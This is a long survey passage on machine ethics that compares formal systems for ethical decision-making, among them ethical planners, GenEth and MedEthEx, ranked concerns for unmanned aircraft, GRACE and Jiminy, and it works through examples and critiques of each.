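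Benninger tested several variants on four puzzles based on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares. In these puzzles, the player could also run over a cat, and leaving a crate on a railway line would cause a train crash. The last column gives the times, with two different cost estimates, for the variant that searched without a penalty and checked only finished plans.

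| Puzzle | Cost of plan, ordinary A* | Cost of permissible plan | Search time for permissible plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.002–0.01 s |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 0.04 s |
| 3 | 5 | 22 | 0.2–0.6 s |
| 4 | 5 | 22 | 809–851 s |

Puzzle 4 is puzzle 3 plus an unavoidable train crash at the first time step. The crash doesn't change what the player should do, but it means that every plan ends with at least one bad fact. To approve the 22-step solution, the program had to go through about four million shortened plans. The variants that calculated the full penalty during the search found nothing within an hour. Searching with a cruder penalty, which counted every bad fact whether or not the player had caused it, took 744 to 775 seconds.

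In another of Benninger's examples, the wording of the actions can change the verdict. A crate is on the railway line from the start, and a train is coming. The player walks two squares to the right and pushes a different crate onto its goal, and the train crashes. If the player had skipped the first step, the same push would have moved the crate off the line. The program doesn't detect this if the second step reads "move from square 2 to square 3", because a player who skipped the first step isn't on square 2. It then skips the remaining steps too and approves the plan. With the step rewritten as "move right", the program rejects the plan and finds one that clears the line first. Benninger ran the tests with the less reliable wording because preparing the rewritten version of this small example for the planner took 33 seconds instead of 0.07.

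Benninger treats the rejection as the correct verdict, but it is odd for a do-no-harm principle. The crate was on the line before the player arrived. The principle permits the player to do nothing, and the train would have crashed in that case too. The plan is forbidden only because an arbitrary selection of its steps would have prevented the crash by accident. Checking every combination of steps rules out plans in which agents undo their own rescues, but it also rules out plans because of harms the agents had no part in.

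Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, use a simpler test, under which a plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. This lets them build the principle into the planning task, so an ordinary planner finds only permissible plans. For the intrinsic-value principle, they delete all bad actions. For do-no-harm, they give each bad fact a marker that switches on when an action produces the fact, and they change the goal so that no bad fact whose marker is on may hold at the end. For the utilitarian principle, the program tries possible final states from best to worst until the planner can reach one, and accepts that state only if it includes the original goal.

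With this test, checking a plan for do-no-harm takes a single pass through its steps. The test also forbids shooting the poisoned man, since his death is an effect of the shot. But the planning model has no timed events, so the modeller has to write delayed harms into the actions by hand. In the switch case, for example, a direct effect of pulling the lever is that one person "will die". Krarup and colleagues developed the method mainly to answer questions about why a robot chose one plan rather than another.

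### Rules proposed by a language model

In all these systems, a person decides which actions and facts are bad. Tammy Zhong, Yang Song and Maurice Pagnucco at the University of New South Wales give part of this work to a large language model. In their example, an autonomous car may be justified in taking an unauthorised shortcut if its passenger urgently needs a hospital, but not if the trip is for leisure. The principle of beneficence (doing good) applies to both journeys, but each needs a different rule.

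*Generation of Ethical Rules Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that prompts a large language model for rules that fit a particular planning problem and a few broad principles, such as privacy and beneficence. The pipeline then converts the rules into extra costs for actions, and an ordinary planner looks for a plan with a low total cost. The tests covered nine scenarios in three domains. The rules scored an average of 0.82 on Sentence-BERT similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, and the conversion into code succeeded in 82.2% of cases with minimal manual edits. Neither figure shows that the rules were morally right. Two rules can score as very similar even when one contains a "not" that reverses the other.

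*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) adds an interface that lets a person control the rules. The user uploads the planning problem and chooses the principles. The language model proposes rules, with reasons for each, and the user can edit, delete or add rules and rate the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The model then writes the code, which the user checks. Finally, the program shows the resulting plan next to the one the planner would have produced without the rules. The built-in examples cover autonomous vehicles, elderly care, and firefighting and rescue.

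Zhong and colleagues report no user study of the interface, and the performance figures they cite come from the earlier pipeline. They also concede that the interface's intended users, domain experts, would have to check code in a planning language they are unlikely to know.

The output is also weaker than a verdict of permissibility. Breaking a rule adds to a plan's cost but doesn't exclude the plan, so if every plan that reaches the goal breaks a rule, the planner still returns one of them. The user has to look at the plan to find out whether it breaks a rule. The Asimovian principle would forbid every plan in such a case and leave the robot with nothing to do.

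## Can a machine learn how to weigh one duty against another?

A user of *Principles2Plan* who rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5 must already know how much each one matters. W. D. Ross, whose theory the Andersons' program W.D. is based on, gave no such ranking. In 1930 he listed seven duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. Any of these prima facie duties can give way to a weightier one. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* gives the example that someone may break a promise if keeping it would cause great harm.

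Ross held that avoiding harm generally matters more than doing good, but otherwise left conflicts between duties to intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, since they can always claim that the duty favouring it is the weightiest. They instead follow the philosopher John Rawls's proposal to go back and forth between principles and judgements about particular cases until the two fit. They collect dilemmas in which duties conflict but ethicists agree on the right action. A program then searches for a rule that gives the agreed answers, and the researchers test the rule on further cases and revise it if it fails.

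### Four patients who refuse treatment

W.D. gave each duty a weight, added up each action's weighted scores, and adjusted the weights when the result conflicted with a user's judgement. Its successor, the medical adviser MedEthEx, instead uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from positive and negative examples.

When a patient refuses treatment, MedEthEx advises the doctor either to accept the refusal or to try again to change the patient's mind. It weighs the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. The harm at stake and the loss of benefit can each be absent, moderate or severe. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not, as when the patient is misinformed or depressed. This gives 18 possible cases (3 × 3 × 2), and the program learned from the four shown in the table.

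| The patient refuses | Agreed answer | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. a life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| 2. a drug that would ease a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 3. chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
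| 4. simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, apparently because of depression | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Each number is the agreed option's score for a duty minus the other option's score. For the religious patient, accepting scores −2 for harm, −2 for benefit and +2 for autonomy, while trying again scores +2, +2 and −1.

From these four cases, MedEthEx learned that the doctor should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and either any harm or a severe loss of benefit is at stake. This rule is consistent with Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, although nobody had programmed that in.

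Anderson and colleagues state that fixed weights cannot capture how the duties relate, and the four patients show why. Let h, b and a be the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. The agreed answers for patients 2 and 4 require a > b and 2b > a, so a must be greater than 0. The answer for patient 1 requires 3a > 4(h + b), and the one for patient 3 requires h + b > a. These can't both be true when a is positive, because 4(h + b) would be more than 4a and less than 3a.

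However, the four patients' cases rule out fixed weights only if scores stop at 2. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead of +2, weights of 1.1 for harm, 0.6 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would give the same answers as the learned rule in all 18 cases.

The Andersons reused the rule in EthEl, a program for elder care that reminds patients to take their medication and decides when to notify an overseer, usually a doctor, that a patient has refused. The overseer enters how much harm or loss of benefit a missed dose could cause and how many hours this would take. The scores change as the hours pass, and EthEl notifies the overseer once notifying is preferable under the rule. Notifying replaces "try again" in the original rule. The rule may not carry over, because reporting a patient to her doctor may intrude on her autonomy more than trying again to persuade her.

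### How GenEth represents a dilemma

MedEthEx's designers chose the duties and their scales in advance. Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe GenEth, a more general program that starts without any duties and builds up duties and scales in a dialogue with an ethicist.

- A **feature** is something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm. A whole number records how far it is present (positive) or absent (negative).
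- A **duty** is a duty to minimise or maximise one feature.
- An **action** is a list of numbers, one per duty, which are positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.
- A **case** is the difference between two such lists. The positive case is the better action minus the worse one, and the negative case is the reverse.
- A **principle** is a set of clauses joined by "or". Each clause sets a lower bound for the difference in each duty.

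In symbols, action a₁ is ethically preferable to action a₂ if

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ),

where Δdᵢ is a₁'s score for duty i minus a₂'s score, and vᵢ,ⱼ is the lower bound for duty i in clause j. A principle "covers" a case if at least one clause is true of it. It should cover every positive case and no negative one.

### Learning when a car should take control

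In Anderson and Anderson's main example, a driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, and the car has to decide whether to take control. The first two cases involve the duties to prevent collisions, to stay in lane and to respect the driver's autonomy.

In case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to leave the driver in control, so the positive case is (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2).

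GenEth starts with the lowest possible bounds, (−2, −2, −2), which cover every case. It then raises them until they no longer cover the negative case. Raising the third bound to −1 is enough, so the rule after one case is Δautonomy ≥ −1.

In case 2, the driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1) and is the better option, while leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1). The positive case is (0, 2, −2) and the negative case is (0, −2, 2). The old rule gets both wrong, so GenEth starts again from the lowest bounds. Raising the bounds for lane and autonomy to −1 excludes both negative cases, but it also excludes the positive case 2. GenEth therefore adds another clause and raises its bound for staying in lane to 1. The new rule is

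(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1.

| Case | Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 | Δlane ≥ 1 | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (0, 0, 2) | true | false | yes |
| 1 reversed: (0, 0, −2) | false | false | no |
| 2: (0, 2, −2) | false | true | yes |
| 2 reversed: (0, −2, 2) | false | false | no |

Four more cases add duties to keep within the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm to people. From all six, GenEth learned that one action is preferable to another if

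1. Δlane ≥ 1, or
2. Δcollision ≥ 1, or
3. Δharm ≥ 1, or
4. Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1, or
5. Δlane, Δautonomy, Δspeed and Δharm are all ≥ −1.

Here "collision", "speed" and "harm" stand for preventing collisions, keeping within the limit and preventing harm, so higher numbers are better.

| Case | Better option | Collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm | Clauses satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver avoids an object by changing lanes | leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 5 |
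| 2. Driver weaves with nothing ahead | take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | leave | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) | 3 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) | 2, 3 |
| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the limit without an excuse | take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) | 4 |
| 6. Driver fails to brake for a person ahead | take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) | 3 |

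(The article's text assigns case 1 to the fourth clause and case 5 to the fifth, which doesn't match the printed order of the rule.)

### What the rule does with new cases

Suppose a driver is only slightly over the speed limit. A natural encoding represents taking control as (0, 0, −1, 1, 0) and leaving the driver in control as (0, 0, 1, −1, 0). The difference is (0, 0, −2, 2, 0), which satisfies clause 4, while the reverse difference satisfies no clause. Under these clauses, the car should therefore take control, which many drivers would find excessive.

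GenEth raises a bound only as far as needed to exclude the negative cases. The ethicist's example of speeding without an excuse had a difference of 4 for speed, but a bound of 1 was enough, so the clause also applies to much milder speeding. An ethicist who disagrees can enter the new case with the opposite answer, and the bound in clause 4 would then have to rise to 3.

A worse problem arises in another new case, where a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver swerves into the empty adjacent lane, and the car could take control to keep to its lane. Suppose taking control scores (0, 1, −1, 0, −1) and leaving the driver in control scores (0, −1, 1, 0, 1). Taking control is preferable by clause 1, because it is better for staying in lane. But leaving the driver in control is also preferable, by clause 3, because it is better for preventing harm. In GenEth, two actions that are each preferable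 to the other count as equally good, so the rule ranks swerving and hitting the pedestrian equally.

Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything a car might face, and call the verdicts on untested cases provisional. One more training case would correct this mistake, but a weighted sum would have avoided it. Weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2, in the order of the table, give the agreed answer in all six driving cases and also rank swerving higher in the seventh. A weighted sum can't rank each of two actions above the other, whereas clauses joined by "or" can whenever the training cases leave a gap.

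### When two cases contradict each other

GenEth has no built-in list of features, so the ethicist has to supply them. Contradictions between cases show where a feature is missing. Anderson and Anderson illustrate this in *GENETH*, an earlier account of the program, with a system that reminds patients to take their medication. If a patient refuses, the system must decide whether to notify an overseer.

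The ethicist first enters a case in which the patient will be harmed without the drug, and the system should notify. In the next case, the drug would only make the patient more comfortable, and the system should not notify. So far the only feature in this case is benefit, which favors notifying. GenEth checks that the better action in every case satisfies at least one duty more, or violates it less, than the alternative. Not notifying fails this check, so GenEth prompts for another feature, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy.

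In another case, the drug would eliminate debilitating symptoms, and the ethicist wants the system to notify. This case has the same scores for benefit and autonomy as the one about comfort, but the opposite answer. The ethicist can change one of the answers, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale. She extends the benefit scale to run from −2 to +2 and gives the larger benefit the higher score. GenEth then learns that notifying is preferable if the difference in benefit is at least 3, among other conditions.

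Later, a patient who would get only a small benefit doesn't answer the reminder. The ethicist wants the overseer notified, although the scores match those of the patient who refused a little extra comfort. A finer scale wouldn't help this time, because the benefit is the same. So she adds a feature called interaction, which is absent when a patient doesn't respond.

This is useful because people who judge cases one at a time easily overlook such inconsistencies. But GenEth checks only that the cases differ in some feature, not that the feature matters morally. An ethicist who favoured one patient for no good reason could resolve the contradiction by adding a feature that only that patient has. Kantians face the same difficulty when they decide which circumstances belong in a maxim.

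### A ranking is not a permission

GenEth's output ranks two actions but doesn't determine whether either is permissible. In the hay bale case, taking control is better than leaving the driver in control, but it still scores −1 for preventing collisions and −1 for autonomy. A do-no-harm principle might forbid both options. To judge permissibility with GenEth, someone has to add a rule, such as that an action is permissible if no available action is better. Under that rule, even a terrible action is permissible if the alternatives are worse.

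Dennis and Fisher report that the Andersons later connected GenEth to a simulated Nao robot, which chooses among six actions, such as charging itself, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer. Choosing the best of the six requires a transitive ranking, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The Andersons describe their principles as transitive, but the learning procedure doesn't ensure this, and the five-clause driving rule is not transitive.

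The robot's features also include both "good" and "readiness", which mostly concerns its battery. Dennis and Fisher conclude that researchers don't yet understand what makes a suitable ethical feature.

Abeer Dyoub, Stefania Costantini and Francesca Lisi have used inductive logic programming to classify single actions by customer-service chatbots, rather than rank pairs of actions. Codes of conduct for customer service are too abstract to apply directly, so the program learns more specific rules from examples of ethical and unethical answers. It writes these rules in answer set programming, which allows exceptions and doesn't require numerical scores for duties.

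### Whose judgement does the machine learn?

MedEthEx learned from answers given in a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and by the project's own ethicist, whose views the team took to reflect a general consensus. Anderson and colleagues note that medicine had only recently moved away from a paternalistic model, in which the doctor is assumed to know best. Ethicists from before that change might have told the doctor to keep pressing the religious patient, and MedEthEx would have learned a different rule from their answers. Even contemporary ethicists disagreed more about this dilemma than about any of the other three on which the Andersons later tested GenEth's rules.

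Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, argue that machines shouldn't learn from moral intuitions. Experiments have found that irrelevant features of a situation influence people's intuitions, and Hooker and Kim add that professional ethicists do no better than anyone else. The evidence for this last claim is indirect because, as they say in a footnote, the review they cite is about whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs, not whether their intuitions are reliable. GenEth can detect a bias that makes an ethicist judge identical cases differently, but not one that affects all her judgements in the same way.

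They also object to representing autonomy as a number. In their example, a company gives false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison, in order to raise its share price. If ten thousand shareholders benefit, they argue, the system has to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid the plan, although −2 would be enough if there were only one. This is a good objection to weighted sums, but it doesn't apply to every rule made of lower bounds. One of MedEthEx's clauses says that accepting a patient's refusal is preferable if the difference in autonomy is at least 3, regardless of harm and benefit. A similar clause could protect the manager however many shareholders there were, provided that no other clause favoured the plan when the benefit was large enough.

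The hardest cases for the method are those on which ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson reply that machines should not make decisions in such cases. They expect these cases to be fairly rare, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another. An extended article, *GenEth* (2018), again predicts consensus in many of the areas where autonomous systems are likely to work. The GenEth system can also help locate a disagreement by showing whether ethicists see different features in a case, score the same features differently or weigh them differently.

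Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may be unable to avoid a decision, since not choosing is itself a choice. How much this matters depends on the machine. A hospital can leave a disputed kind of refusal to its nurses and let the reminder system handle the rest. A moving car can't refer a dilemma to a committee, and if it brakes by default whenever ethicists disagree, its designers have still decided the disputed question in favour of braking.

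## What does the system do when principles disagree?

Disagreement can arise in several ways, and a method that settles one kind may be useless for another. If the robot that could lie to Mr. Smith works from a list of duties, its duty not to deceive him conflicts with its duty to improve his health. If it works from several theories, the utilitarian principle requires the lie while the doctrine of double effect forbids it. Even if it has a single theory and no conflicting duties, it may still lack information about what is valuable, such as how much Mr. Smith minds being deceived.

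### Reporting the disagreement

HERA returns a separate verdict for each principle, without determining which theory is right. Lindner and colleagues see several uses for this. An action that several principles permit may be acceptable to more people. If the verdicts differ, the robot can hesitate, signal uncertainty and ask a person. A designer could also give robots different personalities by giving them different principles.

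HERA's four original principles all permit the crew to throw the biggest person off the boat, but only the utilitarian and Pareto principles permit the lie. Refraining from the lie doesn't avoid the disagreement, because the utilitarian principle forbids refraining.

If the system counts the principles' verdicts as votes, the result depends on which principles someone installed. For example, the Pareto principle permits everything that the utilitarian principle permits, so when both permit an action, the Pareto verdict adds no independent support. Asking a person is safer, but a care robot in a patient's home may not always have someone to ask.

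### Ranking the violations

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed an agent for unmanned aircraft that looks for the least unethical plan rather than a permissible one. The agent therefore always has a plan to act on, which matters when an aircraft's brakes have failed and it can't wait for a decision.

Normally the aircraft follows ordinary plans, which its designers assume to be ethical. If these run out, a route planner proposes new ones and labels each with the ethical concerns that it might violate. Each concern has a rank, and a higher rank means a worse violation. In effect, plan p₁ is more ethical than plan p₂ if

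1. p₂ violates a concern that ranks above every concern p₁ violates, or
2. p₁ violates fewer concerns of some rank than p₂, and their violations match at every higher rank.

Otherwise, the two plans are equally ethical. (The printed version of condition 1 compares p₂'s concerns with themselves, evidently by mistake.)

In the main example, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of staff has strayed onto the area to the right.

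| Route | Concerns at risk (rank) | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | own aircraft (1), people (3) | 3 |
| Straight on | manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left, even though this puts two concerns at risk and going straight puts only one at risk. The number of violations matters only when the worst ones tie. The ranks depend on the phase of flight, since moving ten metres to the left might hit someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air.

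The rule ignores how badly a plan violates a concern and how likely the violation is. If turning right carried a tiny risk of brushing against the member of staff, and turning left were certain to wreck the aircraft, the agent would still turn left. This may be the right policy for an empty aircraft, but it is a substantial moral assumption.

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used model checking to show that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis and Fisher explain that the agent violates a concern only when every other option is worse. This guarantee is relative to the ranking of concerns. In the earlier paper, the program listing for the runway example gives the ranks in reverse, with 4 for damaging the agent's own aircraft and 1 for hitting the manned one. This is presumably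 a slip, since the agent turns left. But under the stated rule, those ranks would send the agent straight into the manned aircraft, and it would still pass a check that it obeys its policy.

*Formal verification of moral values in MAS*, by Bonnet, Mermet and Simon, applies a similar approach to groups of agents. It takes a rule that orders conflicting moral rules by a system of values and derives from it formal properties that a prover can check against an agent's behaviour.

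### Trade-offs within a layer

Under a strict ranking of values, no amount of a lower value can outweigh a higher one. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) relaxes this by sorting values into layers. One version of the MARS system adds up an action's effects on the values within a layer, and a lower layer counts only if actions tie on the higher ones.

Badea's example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and urgently needs more to survive. Carla, who is also diabetic, has some at home, and Hal could take it without her knowledge. Taking it scores +1 for Hal's life, −1 for Carla's life and −1 for property. Leaving it scores the reverse. A selfish Hal, who puts his own life in a layer above hers, takes the insulin. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives in the top layer, where each option scores 0. Property, in the next layer, breaks the tie, so he leaves the insulin.

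It is strange that property decides whether Hal lives, and this happens only because the scores are coarse. Hal will die without the insulin, whereas Carla may have time to get more. Badea mentions that the scores could be fractions. If taking the insulin scores −0.5 for Carla's life and leaving it scores +0.5, the top layer totals 0.5 for taking it and −0.5 for leaving it, so the egalitarian Hal takes it.

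### A hierarchy of principles

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) ranks whole principles instead of concerns or values. Each principle applies under certain conditions and permits some of the available options. The highest-ranked principle that applies determines which options are permissible. If several tie for that rank, an option is permissible only if all of them permit it. The machine then picks the permissible option that best serves its task.

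One example is a hospital robot that can answer a patient's request or recharge its battery. If the request is urgent, the robot must answer it. If the request has low priority and the battery wouldn't last through both the job and the trip back to the charger, the robot must recharge. Otherwise it may do either.

Baum and colleagues give an example against settling such conflicts by assigning each outcome a utility. A robot is next to a patient who needs resuscitating, but it could expect to resuscitate more people later if it recharged now. A robot that maximised expected utility could therefore leave to recharge. They think that it should stay, partly because nobody would trust a robot they had seen walk away.

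However, the hierarchy does not apply any principle below the decisive one. Suppose a designer gave the unmanned aircraft a top principle against hitting manned aircraft and a lower one against hitting people on the ground. The top principle permits turning left or right, so the lower one is never applied and the aircraft may turn right, towards the member of staff. The ranking by Dennis and colleagues avoids this because it also compares the remaining violations. To get the same result from the hierarchy, the designer would have to write a single principle that ranks all three routes.

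The hospital robot also doesn't know how urgent a request is. Baum and colleagues withhold this from it because patients might exaggerate to get quicker service. Since the robot has only probabilities, they propose weighting each principle by its importance and by the probability that it applies. With finite weights, enough lower-ranked considerations can outweigh a higher one. If emergencies have infinite weight, the robot must answer any request that has even the slightest chance of being an emergency, so it would never recharge as long as requests kept coming.

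### Reasons that can lose

The philosopher John Horty treats moral considerations as default rules, whose conclusions hold unless something defeats them. His theories consist of facts, default rules and a priority order over the rules. A rule X → Y means that fact X is a reason to do Y. The rule is triggered when X is true, and any higher-priority triggered rule that supports an incompatible action defeats it.

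Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, applies this to a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It has two rules:

- δ₁: someone is in the water → rescue them.
- δ₂: someone is on the bridge → don't push them off.

If someone is on the bridge and nobody is in the water, only δ₂ applies, and the robot must not push. Now suppose someone is drowning and the robot can reach them in time only by pushing past the person on the bridge. Both rules apply, but the robot can't follow both. If δ₁ has priority, it defeats δ₂ and the robot must carry out the rescue, whereas if δ₂ has priority, the robot must not push. Without a priority, neither rule defeats the other.

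Dargasz suggests that a robot that ranks rescue first, and therefore pushes someone off the bridge, is arguably reasoning soundly. This is hard to accept because, in this example, anyone who falls into the river drowns unless the robot rescues them. The robot would endanger one person's life to save another's, and the rules don't specify whether it could save both. Dargasz discusses the approach's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem.

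### Correcting a machine by giving it a reason

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) builds Horty's rules into an architecture that can surround almost any AI agent. A moral module uses the rules to work out which types of action, such as "protect this information", are permissible. A decision-making module, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action of a permissible type. A guard then checks the action and blocks it if it isn't of a permissible type.

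They illustrate GRACE with an imaginary AI therapist that starts with two rules:

- δ₁: information is private → protect it.
- δ₂: the patient expresses a wish → follow it.

δ₂ has priority over δ₁. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so δ₁ is in play, and no other rule is. The therapist must protect the location, which prevents it from getting help, and it does nothing.

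A moral advisor, who could be a human overseer or a committee, objects that the therapist should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module turns this objection into a new rule, δ₃: harm is foreseeable → report it. It gives δ₃ priority over every rule that applied in the criticised case, here δ₁.

The patient then sends a similar message and adds that he doesn't want anyone to intervene. All three rules now apply. δ₃ defeats δ₁, but nobody has ranked δ₃ against δ₂, so the moral module permits either reporting the danger or respecting the patient's wish. The decision-making module then chooses between them, and may base its choice on how serious the danger is, whether an intervention would work, and how each option affects its own task. If it decides to call for help, the guard can still reject the call if the number isn't an emergency number.

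Advisors can correct this system without knowing any logic, since they only have to say what it should have done and why. But the system generalises broadly from a single correction. δ₃ refers to foreseeable harm of any size, so as written it would also override the privacy of a patient who plans to drink too much at a wedding. If the advisor objected that privacy should take priority there, putting δ₁ above δ₃ would contradict the existing order. The advisor would need to give a more specific reason, such as that the harm was minor.

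How the system handles the second message is more worrying. Jahn and colleagues want to separate moral reasoning from the pursuit of the agent's goals, yet the system sends the unresolved conflict to the module that pursues those goals. An advisor can rank the two rules afterwards, but that may be too late to help the patient.

Dargasz built a prototype with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Prohibitions such as "don't push" filter out actions, while duties such as rescue are tasks the agent learns to perform. In initial tests in simulated bridge worlds, the agent learned reasons from feedback and acted on the obligations it derived from them. The feedback came from a rule-based program instead of a human judge, so the tests don't show how well the agent would learn from people, who may contradict themselves. Dargasz also found shortcomings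 in the architecture and its implementation.

Jahn and colleagues cite this prototype and another for language models as evidence that GRACE is feasible. They leave it to later studies to test how much the moral rules reduce performance, how reliably agents follow them, and whether the system can learn from real overseers.

### Letting the stakeholders argue

GRACE has a single advisor with the final say, but a machine may affect several parties with different norms. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018), by Liao, Pardo, Slavkovik and van der Torre, proposes an artificial adviser that represents all of them. A machine often can't wait for people to reply, so Jiminy stores each party's norms in symbolic form and uses them to construct arguments on that party's behalf. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), Jiminy first examines how the parties' arguments relate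 to one another. If this doesn't settle the matter, it combines their norms. If that also fails, it applies rules about whose view takes precedence in the circumstances.

For example, suppose the camera in a smart home shows an elderly tenant lying on the floor. Her family's stand-in argues that there may be an emergency, so the system should send them the picture. Her own stand-in argues that pictures are private, so it should send nothing. These two arguments attack each other. The manufacturer's stand-in argues that the movement sensors show her doing her floor exercises, so there is no emergency. This attacks the family's argument, and nothing attacks the manufacturer's. A standard procedure accepts every argument that has no attackers, rejects the arguments those attack, and repeats with the ones that remain. It accepts the manufacturer's argument, rejects the family's and then accepts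 the tenant's, so the picture stays private without anyone having to decide whether the family matters more than the tenant.

Now suppose the tenant has really fallen. The manufacturer's norms classify a fall as a medical emergency, and the family's norms require an ambulance in any medical emergency. The call for an ambulance follows only from both sets of norms together, and no one has to see the picture. If the family still wanted to see it, Jiminy would need a precedence rule, such as one that lets the tenant's view prevail unless she is unconscious.

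Applying precedence last makes sense because many apparent conflicts disappear once everyone's information is shared. But someone has to choose the parties, and a visitor who also appears in the picture may go unrepresented. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* argues more generally that eliciting values from stakeholders isn't enough to guarantee that an ethical system is correct.

### Not knowing what is good

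Lindner and colleagues also consider a robot that is certain of its principle but not of its values. In their puzzle, Cake or Death, the robot can bake people a cake or kill three people, and it doesn't know which is good. The robot has four causal agency models with different utilities and a probability for each. They call this a doxastic (belief-related) causal agency model.

| | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ | M₄ |
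|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of cake | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Utility of three deaths | −3 | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| Initial belief | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After praise for a cake | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After condemnation of a death | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The robot learns from people's reactions. It assumes that the probability of observing praise for something is 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it isn't, and the reverse for condemnation. When somebody praises a cake, the robot multiplies its belief in M₂ and M₄ by 0.8 and in M₁ and M₃ by 0.2. This gives 0.05, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.20 for M₁ to M₄. It then divides each by their sum, 0.5, so that they add up to 1. When somebody condemns a death, it does the same with 0.8 for M₁ and M₂ and 0.2 for M₃ and M₄.

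The robot's "belief in permissibility" is the total probability of the models in which a principle permits the action. For example, the utilitarian principle permits baking in M₁ and M₂, where killing is worse, so the final belief is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80.

| Principle | Action | Permitted in | Initially | After praise | After condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | bake | M₁, M₂ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
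| Utilitarian | kill | M₃, M₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Double effect | bake | M₂, M₄ | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Double effect | kill | M₃, M₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pareto | bake | M₁, M₂, M₄ | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Pareto | kill | M₁, M₃, M₄ | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The praise doesn't change the utilitarian row because learning that cake is good doesn't show whether something else is better. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether human utilitarians also find such information less useful.

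By the end, all three principles favour baking, but the Pareto robot still has a belief of 0.36 that killing three people is permissible. The model doesn't specify how high this number must be before the robot may act. It also doesn't record the reliability of the people whose reactions it observes. If one person then praised a death, perhaps as a joke, the robot's belief that deaths are good would rise from 0.20 back to 0.50.

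### Not knowing which theory is right

Belief in permissibility also does not reflect how much is at stake, since a mistake about cake counts as much as a mistake about deaths. An alternative is to weight each utility by its probability. After the praise for the cake, baking has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and killing has 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0. A robot that maximises expected utility would already prefer baking, although its belief in utilitarian permissibility is still 0.50 for both actions.

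Philosophers have proposed treating uncertainty between whole theories in the same way. An action's expected choiceworthiness is

EC(a) = Σᵢ p(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(a),

where p(Tᵢ) is the probability that theory Tᵢ is right and CWᵢ(a) is how choiceworthy action a is according to that theory. The agent picks the action with the highest total. Unlike a count of verdicts, this allows an improbable theory to prevail if it regards an action as extremely wrong.

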